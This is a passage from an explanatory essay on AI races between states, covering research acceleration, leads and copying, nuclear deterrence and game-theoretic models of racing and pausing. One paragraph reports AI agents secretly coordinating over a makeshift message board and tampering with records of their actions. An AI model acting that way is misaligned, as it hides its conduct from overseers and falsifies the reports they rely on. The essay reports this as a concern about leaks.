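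Chan and colleagues use a closely related measure of the returns to research, also with 1 as the dividing line. They cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If the returns stayed that high after AI had taken over all AI research, and nothing else slowed the work, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

Several things could hinder this. The estimates rest on limited data, and researchers also need compute for experiments, which may have to grow as models grow, though Chan and colleagues call the evidence for this mixed. Some research tasks may also resist automation for a long time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it does per unit of compute, and shows that the slower of the two to improve limits the pace of progress.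 A country's AI researchers could come to use much less compute and still be held back by the tasks they can't do.

Ord adds a limit that simple equations leave out, the time each round of the improvement loop takes. Capability can grow without limit in a finite time only if that time shrinks towards zero. A large training run can now take three months or more. If every round took that long, a six-month lead would amount to at most two rounds, and its importance would depend on how much each round achieved.

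### A six-month lead, worked through

Suppose, for illustration, that the leading country is six months ahead of its only rival. While researchers in both countries work at today's pace, the lead stays constant at the amount of progress they make in six months.

Now suppose that AI takes over the leader's research and makes it ten times faster overnight. The rival is six months short of that point and continues at its old pace. Each month the leader makes ten months of progress and the rival makes one, so the gap grows by nine. After six months, the gap has grown from six months of progress to 60, or five years. Then AI takes over the rival's research too, making it ten times faster, and the gap stops growing.

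On the calendar, the rival has been six months behind the whole time. What changed is how much the leader can do in six months. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, makes the same distinction between a calendar lag and a capability gap. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, also lets the rival learn from the leader. In his model, which he likewise calls illustrative, ideas and methods spread from leader to follower fast enough to close about a tenth of the gap each month. Adding that rate to the example changes it a great deal:

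| Months after the leader speeds up | Gap with no copying | Gap if copying closes a tenth each month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 15 | 14 |
| 3 | 33 | 22 |
| 6 | 60 | 17 |
| 12 | 60 | 9 |

(Gaps are in months of progress at today's pace.)

Copying closes part of the gap directly, and it also lets the rival automate research after about two and a half months instead of six. From then on, both countries move at the same speed, and the rival keeps copying.

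Theft would work faster still. If the rival stole the leader's newest model at the end of the third month, it would close a gap of 33 months at once. But if the rival needed a month to get the model running, the leader would be ten months ahead again. And if the rival had only enough chips to do research at half the leader's speed, the gap would then grow by five months every month, so it would have to keep stealing newer models to keep up.

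Assuming an overnight jump overstates the leader's advantage. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, progress takes about eighteen months to reach the tenfold pace, and a rival six months behind would be speeding up as well. If the rival copies nothing from the leader, the gap at any moment equals the progress the leader made in the previous six months. If the pace rose by a steady percentage each month, that gap would be about 42 months of progress when the leader reached the tenfold pace, instead of the 60 that an overnight jump implies.

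Gan's model also illustrates how much six months could matter. At full speed, the leader takes eighteen months to get from AI that automates the engineering work of machine learning to AI that beats human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes about fifteen months and the second half takes three. A rival following the same path six months behind, without copying, would be less than halfway when the leader finished.

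In Gan's model, a follower that copies the leader gets 81% of its early progress that way. Yet if the leader stopped, the follower would need twelve months to catch up, even though it started only six months behind. Copying helps less as the follower closes in, because there is less left to copy and it has to do more of the work itself.

### Could the leader keep its secrets?

In 2025 the answer was probably no, because a rival state might have been able to steal the leader's model. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a five-level scale of security on which only the top level can withstand a high-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted that any quick fix could take them to level four or five within months. That judgement is more than a year old,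 but unless security has improved a great deal since, a state that badly wants a rival's model has a good chance of stealing it.

A rival may not need to steal the leading model to imitate it. In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of another, so a company that sells access to its best model also gives competitors some of the means to copy it. Announcements can help rivals too. Forethought gives the example of o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI published a graph showing that o1 did better when it had more compute for reasoning, and that alone made similar systems much easier for others to build.

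Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question how large a lead a country would need. If AI improved through numbered levels, they suggest, a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) disputes a broader version of this view, which holds that if AI improves gradually, other projects will always be only slightly behind the leader and can form coalitions against it.

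People who expect a fast intelligence explosion reply that today's leaks are a poor guide to how well secrets will be kept then. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that once AIs do all the research, no human will know the important secrets, so there will be nobody to bribe or poach. A human spy also can't join a company whose staff are all programs, and the leader's superior AI would make its computers harder to attack. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a head start of years (or perhaps months) and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

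The leader could stop distillation by keeping its best models to itself, but it would lose the income from selling them. The commenter's claim about leaks is shakier, because it assumes that the AIs themselves would be easy to stop from leaking. OpenAI had meant the roughly 1,200 agents behind the attack on Hugging Face to work in isolation, but according to Chan and colleagues, they coordinated over a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. A laboratory that replaced its human researchers with AIs that behave like this would still have a problem with leaks.

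### Turning better AI into power

A country that pulled five years ahead would still have only a better computer program. The most dramatic claim about what would happen next is that the program would invent weapons no other country could counter. Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thought it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* repeats another report's claim that a country alone with superintelligence would be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors to the Aztecs".

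Members of Grace's reading group had already argued about that comparison. A few hundred Spaniards twice brought down empires of millions, but they were helped by diseases to which the Aztecs and Incas had no immunity, and by large numbers of local allies. Kokotajlo, joining the discussion years later, thought the allies made the comparison stronger, since an AI could also work through human factions and end up dominant after they had fought each other.

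A superintelligence would still have to get its weapons built. Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?* that a lead in AI does not immediately produce an army of drones, because someone has to mine the minerals, run the factories, train the crews and keep everything supplied. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation can take time. But they worry that a country could still turn a modest military lead into a decisive one in areas less subject to these delays, such as cyberspace.

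Cyber operations are the quickest way to turn better software into power, because they need almost no manufacturing. Attack and defence can both run at the speed of AI, so defenders with equally good systems might keep up, though in the worked example they would be up to five years behind. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon writes that if one side could find every intrusion into its own networks and also disable its enemy's military communications, its conventional forces would become much more effective, at least for a while. He does not know whether this is realistic. If both sides had similar abilities, neither could trust its own systems, and he thinks that might make both a little less willing to start a war.

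Damage to networks also tends to be temporary, so an attacker who switches off a country's communications has to exploit the outage before service returns. Bauschard usefully asks whether the advantage works reliably outside a test, whether the other side can counter it, and whether it will survive the next model release.

The economic route is slower, and a country could follow it without attacking anybody. When economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes never change. Forethought argues that AGI could end this pattern, because a country could use its output to make more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as an economy got larger, and the largest would outgrow the others until it produced over 99% of the world's goods and services. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

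Trade complicates the argument. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the countries that produce the rest traded among themselves, they would form the larger economy and would outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks that leading in AI could raise America's share to about 70%, by analogy with Britain's rise in the industrial revolution. America and its allies together already have more than half. Even with a majority, no country can make advanced chips alone, so breaking with the rest of the world would be very costly at first.

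Forethought finds that the hardest objection to answer is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. American AI companies would compete to sell their systems abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. German workers might follow instructions from a superintelligence in California to convert a factory to making robots, and the robots would then be in Germany. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Its own companies would lose sales as a result and would probably fight the effort.

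*Decisive Economic Advantage* reports 4,000 simulations of a leader and a follower. Between 40% and 60% of them, depending on the assumptions, ended with the leader earning a hundred times as much as the follower and still pulling away. These shares depend on the ranges of inputs used in the model, so they are not real-world probabilities. With an intelligence explosion, the median time to reach the hundredfold gap was about ten years, though it sometimes took only three. In the few runs where the leader reached it without an explosion, mostly by reinvesting its income in computing hardware, the median was about fourteen and a half years.

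Ten years gives rivals plenty of time to respond, but the simulations suggest they would have to start early. When the follower waited until the leader was five times richer before trying to slow the leader's research and expansion, the follower avoided domination in over 90% of cases without an explosion but only 12% of cases with one. The model has two blocs and no alliances, and it measures income, though a country with a hundredth of its rival's income could still have nuclear weapons.

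### Would nuclear weapons still protect the others?

A country with nuclear weapons can destroy an invader's cities even after losing every battle. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a minuscule economy. Before 1945, a determined great power could have overrun such a country, but now nobody dares to. America has not been able to force the Kim family to give up its nuclear weapons either, despite its own enormous superiority in weapons. If nuclear deterrence survives superintelligence, the leading country cannot achieve "complete world domination", however rich or inventive it becomes.

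Superintelligence might defeat nuclear deterrence in two ways. It might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, so that the leading country could destroy them all in a first strike, or it might make missile defence good enough to stop whatever the enemy launched. Aschenbrenner thought that the leading country's military advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry more about the attempt to defeat deterrence. If countries merely suspected that a rival could find their weapons, they might put their forces on hair-trigger alert.

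Fearon doubts that either method would work, even for a machine far cleverer than people. In a first strike, thousands of sensors, missiles and people would all have to perform as planned at the same moment, and nobody could rehearse it. The defender can make the problem harder by using decoys, moving and hiding weapons, and cutting command systems off from outside networks. It can also make choices at random, for example by tossing a coin in a closed room, which no machine could predict, however intelligent, because it wouldn't have the information it needed.

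Fearon thinks missile defence is even less promising, because the attacker can build more missiles, make their paths unpredictable or deliver weapons by other means. Russia has already developed new delivery systems, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. Fearon admits one exception, a superintelligence that could control the minds of a country's leaders, but he thinks people would then probably have several worse problems than nuclear weapons.

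His argument is strong because it holds even if a first strike would succeed, as long as the attacker can't know that in advance. A government that was 95% sure would still be accepting a one-in-twenty chance of losing some of its cities to gain a supremacy it might obtain more safely by waiting.

Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon discounts superintelligence because it is hard to conceive of, which doesn't make the threat improbable. They cite a comparison with gorillas wondering how to defeat human beings. Their objection is a fair warning against confidence, but it doesn't explain how superintelligence would let one country dominate others. Fearon replies that we can't discuss policy sensibly if we may imagine such a machine having any power at all. Racing to get it first would also make little sense, on Fearon's account, because nobody could safely trust their own government with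 it.

If the leading country did research ten times faster than its rival, it might find a weakness that the rival could not repair in time, because countermeasures take years to build. But the leader would also need time to manufacture whatever it used to find and destroy the rival's existing submarines and launchers. Fearon expects a delay like this between almost every idea and its use.

Even if he is right, his argument doesn't cover most states, because they have no nuclear weapons. He also accepts that the first country to make good use of AGI on the battlefield might seize territory that a nuclear rival cared about but did not consider vital. The leading country could fall well short of Bostrom's definition and still become the most powerful state in history, dominating most countries while leaving a few nuclear ones alone.

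### Inventing a technology and using it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that getting to a technology first matters as much as both sides of this argument assume. According to the summary in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), he argues that technological leadership depends less on breakthrough inventions than on how well a country spreads new technology. He calls this process diffusion and, in a podcast for the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025), defined it as the spread of a technology across a population of users.

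In an interview in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding argued that Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands because it gradually spread machine-making and mechanisation through its whole economy. He mainly disputes the idea that great powers rise by dominating the most exciting new industry of their day, for which the usual example is Britain and cotton textiles. Technologies with uses almost everywhere take a particularly long time to raise productivity. Electricity took three to four decades to do so noticeably, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *AI Race Through Geopolitical Lens*.

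If AI follows this pattern, a country could reach superintelligence first and still lose to one that got there a year later but put it to work in more factories, hospitals and offices. Ding disagrees with Kai-Fu Lee that this favours China. He finds that China is considerably worse at spreading technology than the usual accounts suggest, as Lawfare notes in introducing an interview with him.

Ding's history is persuasive about technologies that people had to learn to use, such as steam engines and dynamos, but a superintelligence might design the new factory, write its software and train its workers. Anyone who expects a fast explosion will therefore reject the comparison with electricity. Fearon gives a reason to think that some of the delay would remain. Adopting a new technology involves thousands of small decisions by people who want different things and know things that others don't.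 Better advice does not remove their disagreements, and an army or a ministry can ignore it for years.

### What kind of AI, and whose?

Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues in *The AI Balance of Power* (Segal, 2026) that the answer depends on the path AI takes. Many leaders of the top laboratories, he notes, expect models to keep improving predictably as they grow. If these leaders are right, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years and transform the strategic landscape. Other researchers are more sceptical. If progress needs new breakthroughs or runs into bottlenecks, countries such as India, Japan and South Korea might gain more from using AI widely in their economies than from inventing it, much as Ding's theory predicts.

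Segal thinks that if the best models continued to require colossal amounts of energy, computing power and money, and could also rapidly improve themselves, the middle powers would never catch up with the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. The United States produced forty notable models in 2024, China fifteen and Europe three. Rapid self-improvement could leave most of the world behind without giving either leading power dominance over the other.

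People who expect a fast intelligence explosion can use Ord's mathematics to argue that, if progress accelerates steeply enough, a country a few months behind the leader would be in much the same position as a middle power. Bostrom made a similar point in 2014, when he argued that a project might begin its own takeoff before the leader had finished and still be far inferior when the leader reached superintelligence. However, he was describing projects rather than countries. The laboratories closest to superintelligence are private companies, and Segal warns that one of them might use it to seize power for itself. To dominate other countries, the United States government would first need to control the company that built the superintelligence, and the company would need to be able to control the system.

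## Why would rivals race if racing endangers them all?

Suppose a government speeds up its work on AI because it fears a rival will reach superintelligence first. The rival notices and speeds up too, and both may end up in more danger than if neither had sped up. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which what one state does to feel safe makes others feel less safe, so they respond in kind.

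The security dilemma is worst when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, a point usually credited to a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis. AI makes the two especially hard to tell apart, because a model that finds weaknesses in software helps its owner both to repair its own networks and to break into other people's. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of what it can do are imprecise, so two governments may disagree about which is ahead, and in a crisis both might expect to win a war.

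The security dilemma explains how two governments that only want to be safe could start racing. Whether they could stop depends on what each would gain by racing while the other held back. Game theory is the mathematics of such choices, where each side's result also depends on what the other decides.

### How one number changes the game

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the American research organisation RAND, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In it, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both stay silent than if both talk. In the stag hunt, which goes back to Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone, so each stays at his post only if he trusts the other to do the same. Trust doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma,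 because even a suspect who is certain the other will stay silent does better by talking.

Seventy-five years later, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), also at RAND, showed in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that a race to AGI could be either game. In their model, two countries each choose once, at the same time, between developing AGI carefully and racing, which is faster but neglects the risks. Exactly one gets AGI first. If they make the same choice, they have equal chances, and if only one races, it is more likely to win. Racing by either country harms both equally, and this harm represents the added danger of misuse, war or loss of control.

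Suppose, for illustration, that getting AGI first is worth 10, that a careful country has a 20% chance of beating a racing one, and that the danger from racing reduces the value of each country's outcome by 2. Keeping these numbers fixed, we can vary the value of coming second from 1, where a rival's win is nearly a total loss, to 5, where it is a setback.

| This country's choice | Second place worth 1, rival careful | Second place worth 1, rival races | Second place worth 5, rival careful | Second place worth 5, rival races |
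|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5.5 | 0.8 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Race | 6.2 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 5.5 |

(Each figure is this country's average payoff. The rival faces the same choices and payoffs.)

When second place is worth 1, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both countries therefore race and get 3.5 each, although each would have got 5.5 if both had been careful, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. When second place is worth 5, a country does best to be careful if its rival is careful and to race if its rival races, as in a stag hunt.

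By racing against a careful rival, a country raises its chance of winning from 50% to 80%. That gain is worth 0.3 times the difference in value between first and second place, or 2.7 when second place is worth 1 and 1.5 when it is worth 5. The danger subtracts 2 in both cases, so racing leaves the country better off only in the first. Abraham and colleagues write the condition for a prisoner's dilemma as (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c, where x is a careful country's chance of winning against a racing one, A and B are the values of first and second place, and c is the loss from the danger. With the numbers in the table, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when second place is worth more than about 3.3.

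A stag hunt can still end in a race. With second place worth 5, a country should be careful only if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will be careful too. If second place were worth 8, it would need to be only 30% sure. Making defeat less frightening helps even when the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because each country needs less trust in the other to choose caution.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, as it is usually called. People who want the United States to race usually believe that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. Katzke and Futerman reply that, if both beliefs are true, a race raises the risk of war between great powers, loss of control, and the undermining of liberal democracy. A philosophy teacher's online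 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, also rejects the usual label.

But belief in a decisive advantage both discourages and encourages racing. It makes a race look more dangerous, which raises c, and it makes second place look worse, which lowers B. Katzke and Futerman are right about the game if the danger grows by more than the prize does, and people who agree on the game theory can still disagree about whether it does.

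The result also assumes, less obviously, that a second racer adds no danger to that created by the first. Suppose instead that the danger subtracts 2 from each country's payoff when one country races and 5 when both do. If second place is worth 1, a country facing a racing rival would then get 0.5 by racing and 0.8 by being careful. This is the game of chicken, in which each driver hopes the other will swerve. Abraham and colleagues think chicken is unrealistic under their own assumptions, but they accept that the game could change if the danger grew with the number of racers.

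### *Racing to the Precipice*

Besides deciding whether to race, countries can choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled that choice, and much of the later work builds on it.

In one model of such a race, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s. Otherwise, it causes a disaster for everybody.

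A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an e of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an e of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity measures how bad a rival's win is compared with a disaster, much like the number that changed the game in the payoff table.

The range of capability, μ, determines how much a team can gain by dropping precautions. If μ is 1, the weakest possible team could match the strongest by dropping all its precautions while the strongest kept all of its own. If μ is 4, dropping every precaution makes up for only a quarter of the range, so capability usually decides the race.

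In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All n teams choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning.

Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

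s = μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1.

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With μ = 1, two teams with the greatest enmity (e = 1) choose s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If their enmity falls to 0.5, they choose s = 1 and the chance of disaster falls to zero. Five teams with e = 1 choose s = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

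None of these teams is reckless or mistaken. With e = 1, each of the two teams gets an average payoff of 0.25, although each would get 0.5 if both chose complete safety. But if one team did choose complete safety, the other could gain by taking slightly less care, and they would keep undercutting each other until safety fell to 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend reducing enmity and the number of teams, for example by merging projects, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims.

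### Why knowing more can raise the danger

In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams are always at least as safe when they know nothing about where they stand as when they do know. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams with e = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Range of capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
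| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes more care the stronger it is. If two teams are bitter rivals, each chooses a safety level equal to half its own capability, up to complete safety. The stronger team wins, so the winner is dangerous only when both teams are weak.

When both teams' capabilities are known, only the gap between them matters. With e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, because if it took more care, the other team could overtake it by cutting corners. A leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses 0.5, but one that is only 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1, and the chance of disaster is then 90%.

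As skill becomes more important, two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak, which is why the last column of the table falls most slowly. This ranking can reverse. If μ and e are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% when both capabilities are public, 78% when each team knows only its own, and 50% when the teams know neither. An extra team can also make things safer in one situation, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the best of many teams is unlikely to be weak.

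### When the leader might still lose

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. Its two states also trade safety for performance, but better performance only improves a state's chance of winning. The size of the improvement depends on a number called decisiveness, m. A state that is 0.1 ahead in performance has about a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 73% when m is 10, and more than 99% when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the two-team version of *Racing to the Precipice*.

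States hold back when decisiveness (how much a lead improves the odds of winning) is low, because cutting corners gains them little. They take more risks as decisiveness rises, and most of all when enmity is also high. Publishing both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than keeping them private only in highly decisive races. In the main example, with enmity (e) at 0.9, publishing becomes the more dangerous option when decisiveness (m) reaches about 6, at which a state 0.1 ahead has a 65% chance of winning. Below that point publishing is safer, because some states learn that they are too far behind to compete, and a state that finds itself close to its rival has less reason to gamble on a small advantage.

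Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed, without proving it, that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. When American officials learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

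Their example of rising decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take. It then spent enormous sums on the bomb and went ahead with the first test in 1945, even though some physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb".

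These cases show how the theory might work, but they can't test it, because the researchers chose them to fit. Even so, the atomic bomb fits badly in one respect. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear Germany would lose the war, when their model would predict more care. Perhaps a large project develops its own momentum, which no model of two calculating states includes.

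The race in their model becomes more dangerous in two further situations. If the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, each state gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions and so takes fewer. And if some governments mind disasters less than others (the researchers suggest that autocracies may), a democracy takes less care when racing against such a government than against another democracy.

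A wider gap between rivals makes a race safer when enmity is low and more dangerous when it is high, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe. A rival that is behind, and is only moderately hostile or not very capable, waits until it has caught up before it uses a risky technology.

If decisiveness matters this much, confident talk about AI may itself be dangerous. A laboratory leader who expects models to keep improving predictably as they grow is describing a decisive race, in which every extra month of work counts. But luck might decide the race if superintelligence needs an unknown breakthrough, as some researchers think. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about fast, certain progress could lead governments to take risks that gain them nothing.

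### A moratorium out of self-interest

Many critics of a pause use game theory to argue that no moratorium could last, because each country would do better by continuing to develop AI. An article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, said that a pause by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". But *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) argues that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest if the state thinks loss of control would be bad enough.

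In one model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that pauses keeps working with full precautions, so it can still win. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, but if a pausing state wins, there is none. Victory is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth −C. In a winner-takes-all race, defeat is worth 0, so C is the gap between defeat and catastrophe divided by the gap between victory and defeat.

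With two equally capable states, all the spoils going to the winner, and little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, the paper's formulas give these results:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, and each pauses only if it expects the other to.
- If C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

If the loser keeps some of the benefits, so that defeat is worth 0.3, the two dividing lines fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If the technological uncertainty doubles instead, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that takes risks is then less likely to gain from them.

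A lead can make a joint moratorium harder. Suppose C is 2 and one state leads by 0.2, more than the 0.15 a state gains by racing. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and a catastrophe would spoil its victory, but the laggard races because taking risks is its only good chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion". By contrast, two equal states with the same C could have agreed to pause.

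Letting C exceed 1, which Roussel and colleagues present as a departure from *Racing to the Precipice*, is largely a change of scale. If catastrophe counts as 0 and victory as 1, as in the older paper, then in a winner-takes-all race a C of 1 is equivalent to an enmity of 0.5, and higher values of C are equivalent to lower enmity. In both models, states hold back when they mind a rival's victory much less than they mind a catastrophe. The newer model differs in giving each state only two choices, which makes it possible to calculate when a complete pause would hold.

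The dividing lines are low enough that anyone who thinks human extinction would be a hundred times worse than losing to a rival would conclude that both countries should pause at once, even without a treaty. Governments aren't pausing. They may fear defeat more than the model allows, or doubt that racing carries a 15% risk. If racing gave the same speed at a risk of only 1%, the lowest value of C at which two equal states could agree to pause would rise from 1.6 to about 38.

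The 15% is a judgement. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, though typical estimates for extinction itself were around 5%. Roussel and colleagues chose a figure in between for a broader class of catastrophes. They also assume that pausing removes the danger completely, which may make a moratorium look better than it is.

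The seven researchers argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more damaging, and cite open letters from experts, opinion polls, the Bletchley declaration and the new AI safety institutes. Most of that evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. Little of it shows how Chinese leaders see the risk, and President Trump has since called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. That is a reason to check their optimistic reading of the trend, though it does not affect the mathematics.

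### Companies and disagreement about the danger

All these models treat a country, or a team, as a single player, but several companies in each country build frontier AI models and compete with each other as well as with foreigners. If three American and two Chinese laboratories acted as five bitter rivals rather than two national teams, the first formula in *Racing to the Precipice* would put their safety level at 0.2 instead of 0.5. Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), cites a similar finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed.

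Politicians also compete at home. Roussel and colleagues give the example of an American party that must win a presidential election every four years and may choose policies that help it win at the nation's long-term expense. A country could therefore race even if its national interest favoured a pause.

Governments may also disagree about how dangerous racing is. In the payoff table's stag hunt, second place is worth 5. If one government puts the danger at 2 and the other puts it at 1, racing becomes the better choice for the less worried government whatever its rival does. The more worried government can see this, and its best response to a racing rival is to race too. Both then race because of the less worried government's estimate, which may be wrong. Abraham and colleagues note that their model leaves out such differences in perception.

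### Repeated dealings and verification

Because countries can change course over time, Abraham and colleagues also describe a longer game, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round and both countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, which is when it matters most. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the table, racing against a careful rival is worth 0.7 more than being careful if AGI arrives in that round. If the chance of arrival is 10%, mutual care is stable as long as it earns at least 0.08 more per round than racing. If the chance is 50%, it must earn at least 0.7 more per round.

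It is doubtful that care would earn more than racing, since companies make money by releasing better products first. But the requirement for restraint is weaker if the countries can punish each other. Suppose both are careful until one races, after which both race permanently. If AGI is far enough away, restraint can then last as long as careful development by both earns more than racing by both. Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), adds shared risks that build up over time and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

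In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment and respond to each other. The level of capability that is safe rises steadily as safety research advances. Whenever the more advanced company exceeds that level, both face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

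They find that a low risk of disaster leads to racing and a high risk leads to pacing, in which both companies keep to the safe level. At risks in between, either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do. This middle range runs from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the fastest possible AI development, α is how strongly a company's profit grows with its own capability, and β is how strongly its rival's capability reduces that profit. If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up so that g is 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A constant risk of 0.3 would then rule out a permanent race, whereas with the slower safety research it would rule out lasting restraint.

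Secrecy makes pacing harder in this model. A company that can hide its newest systems for a while can race unnoticed and build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh therefore recommend that companies show outsiders what they have built before releasing it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, information usually raises the danger because players choose only once, so learning that a rival is close just gives them a reason to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, players meet repeatedly, so they can also use what they learn to catch cheating and respond to it.

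Gan calculates how much checking two countries would need to keep an agreement to pause. In his illustrative prisoner's dilemma, each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly breaks the agreement gets 3.2 if it isn't caught in time and 1 if it is, because both then go back to racing. Cheating no longer raises a country's average payoff once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%, since 0.32 × 1 plus 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. Inspectors therefore don't need to catch every cheat to deter a government that cares only about its average payoff, although at that rate a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

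Each country will spend no more on inspections than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, but effective inspections become more expensive as the pause goes on. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a cheat could catch up with the leader faster. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. The other country then has less time to notice, and must inspect more often to keep the same chance of catching a cheat in time. After about 19 months, enough inspections to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement could last about 32 months.

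These figures depend on payoffs Gan chose for illustration. He counts the money inspections cost but not the military secrets they might reveal. Even with affordable inspections, mutual racing remains an equilibrium in his game, because a country that expects its rival to race has no reason to hold back.

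## Has competition in fact weakened safety?

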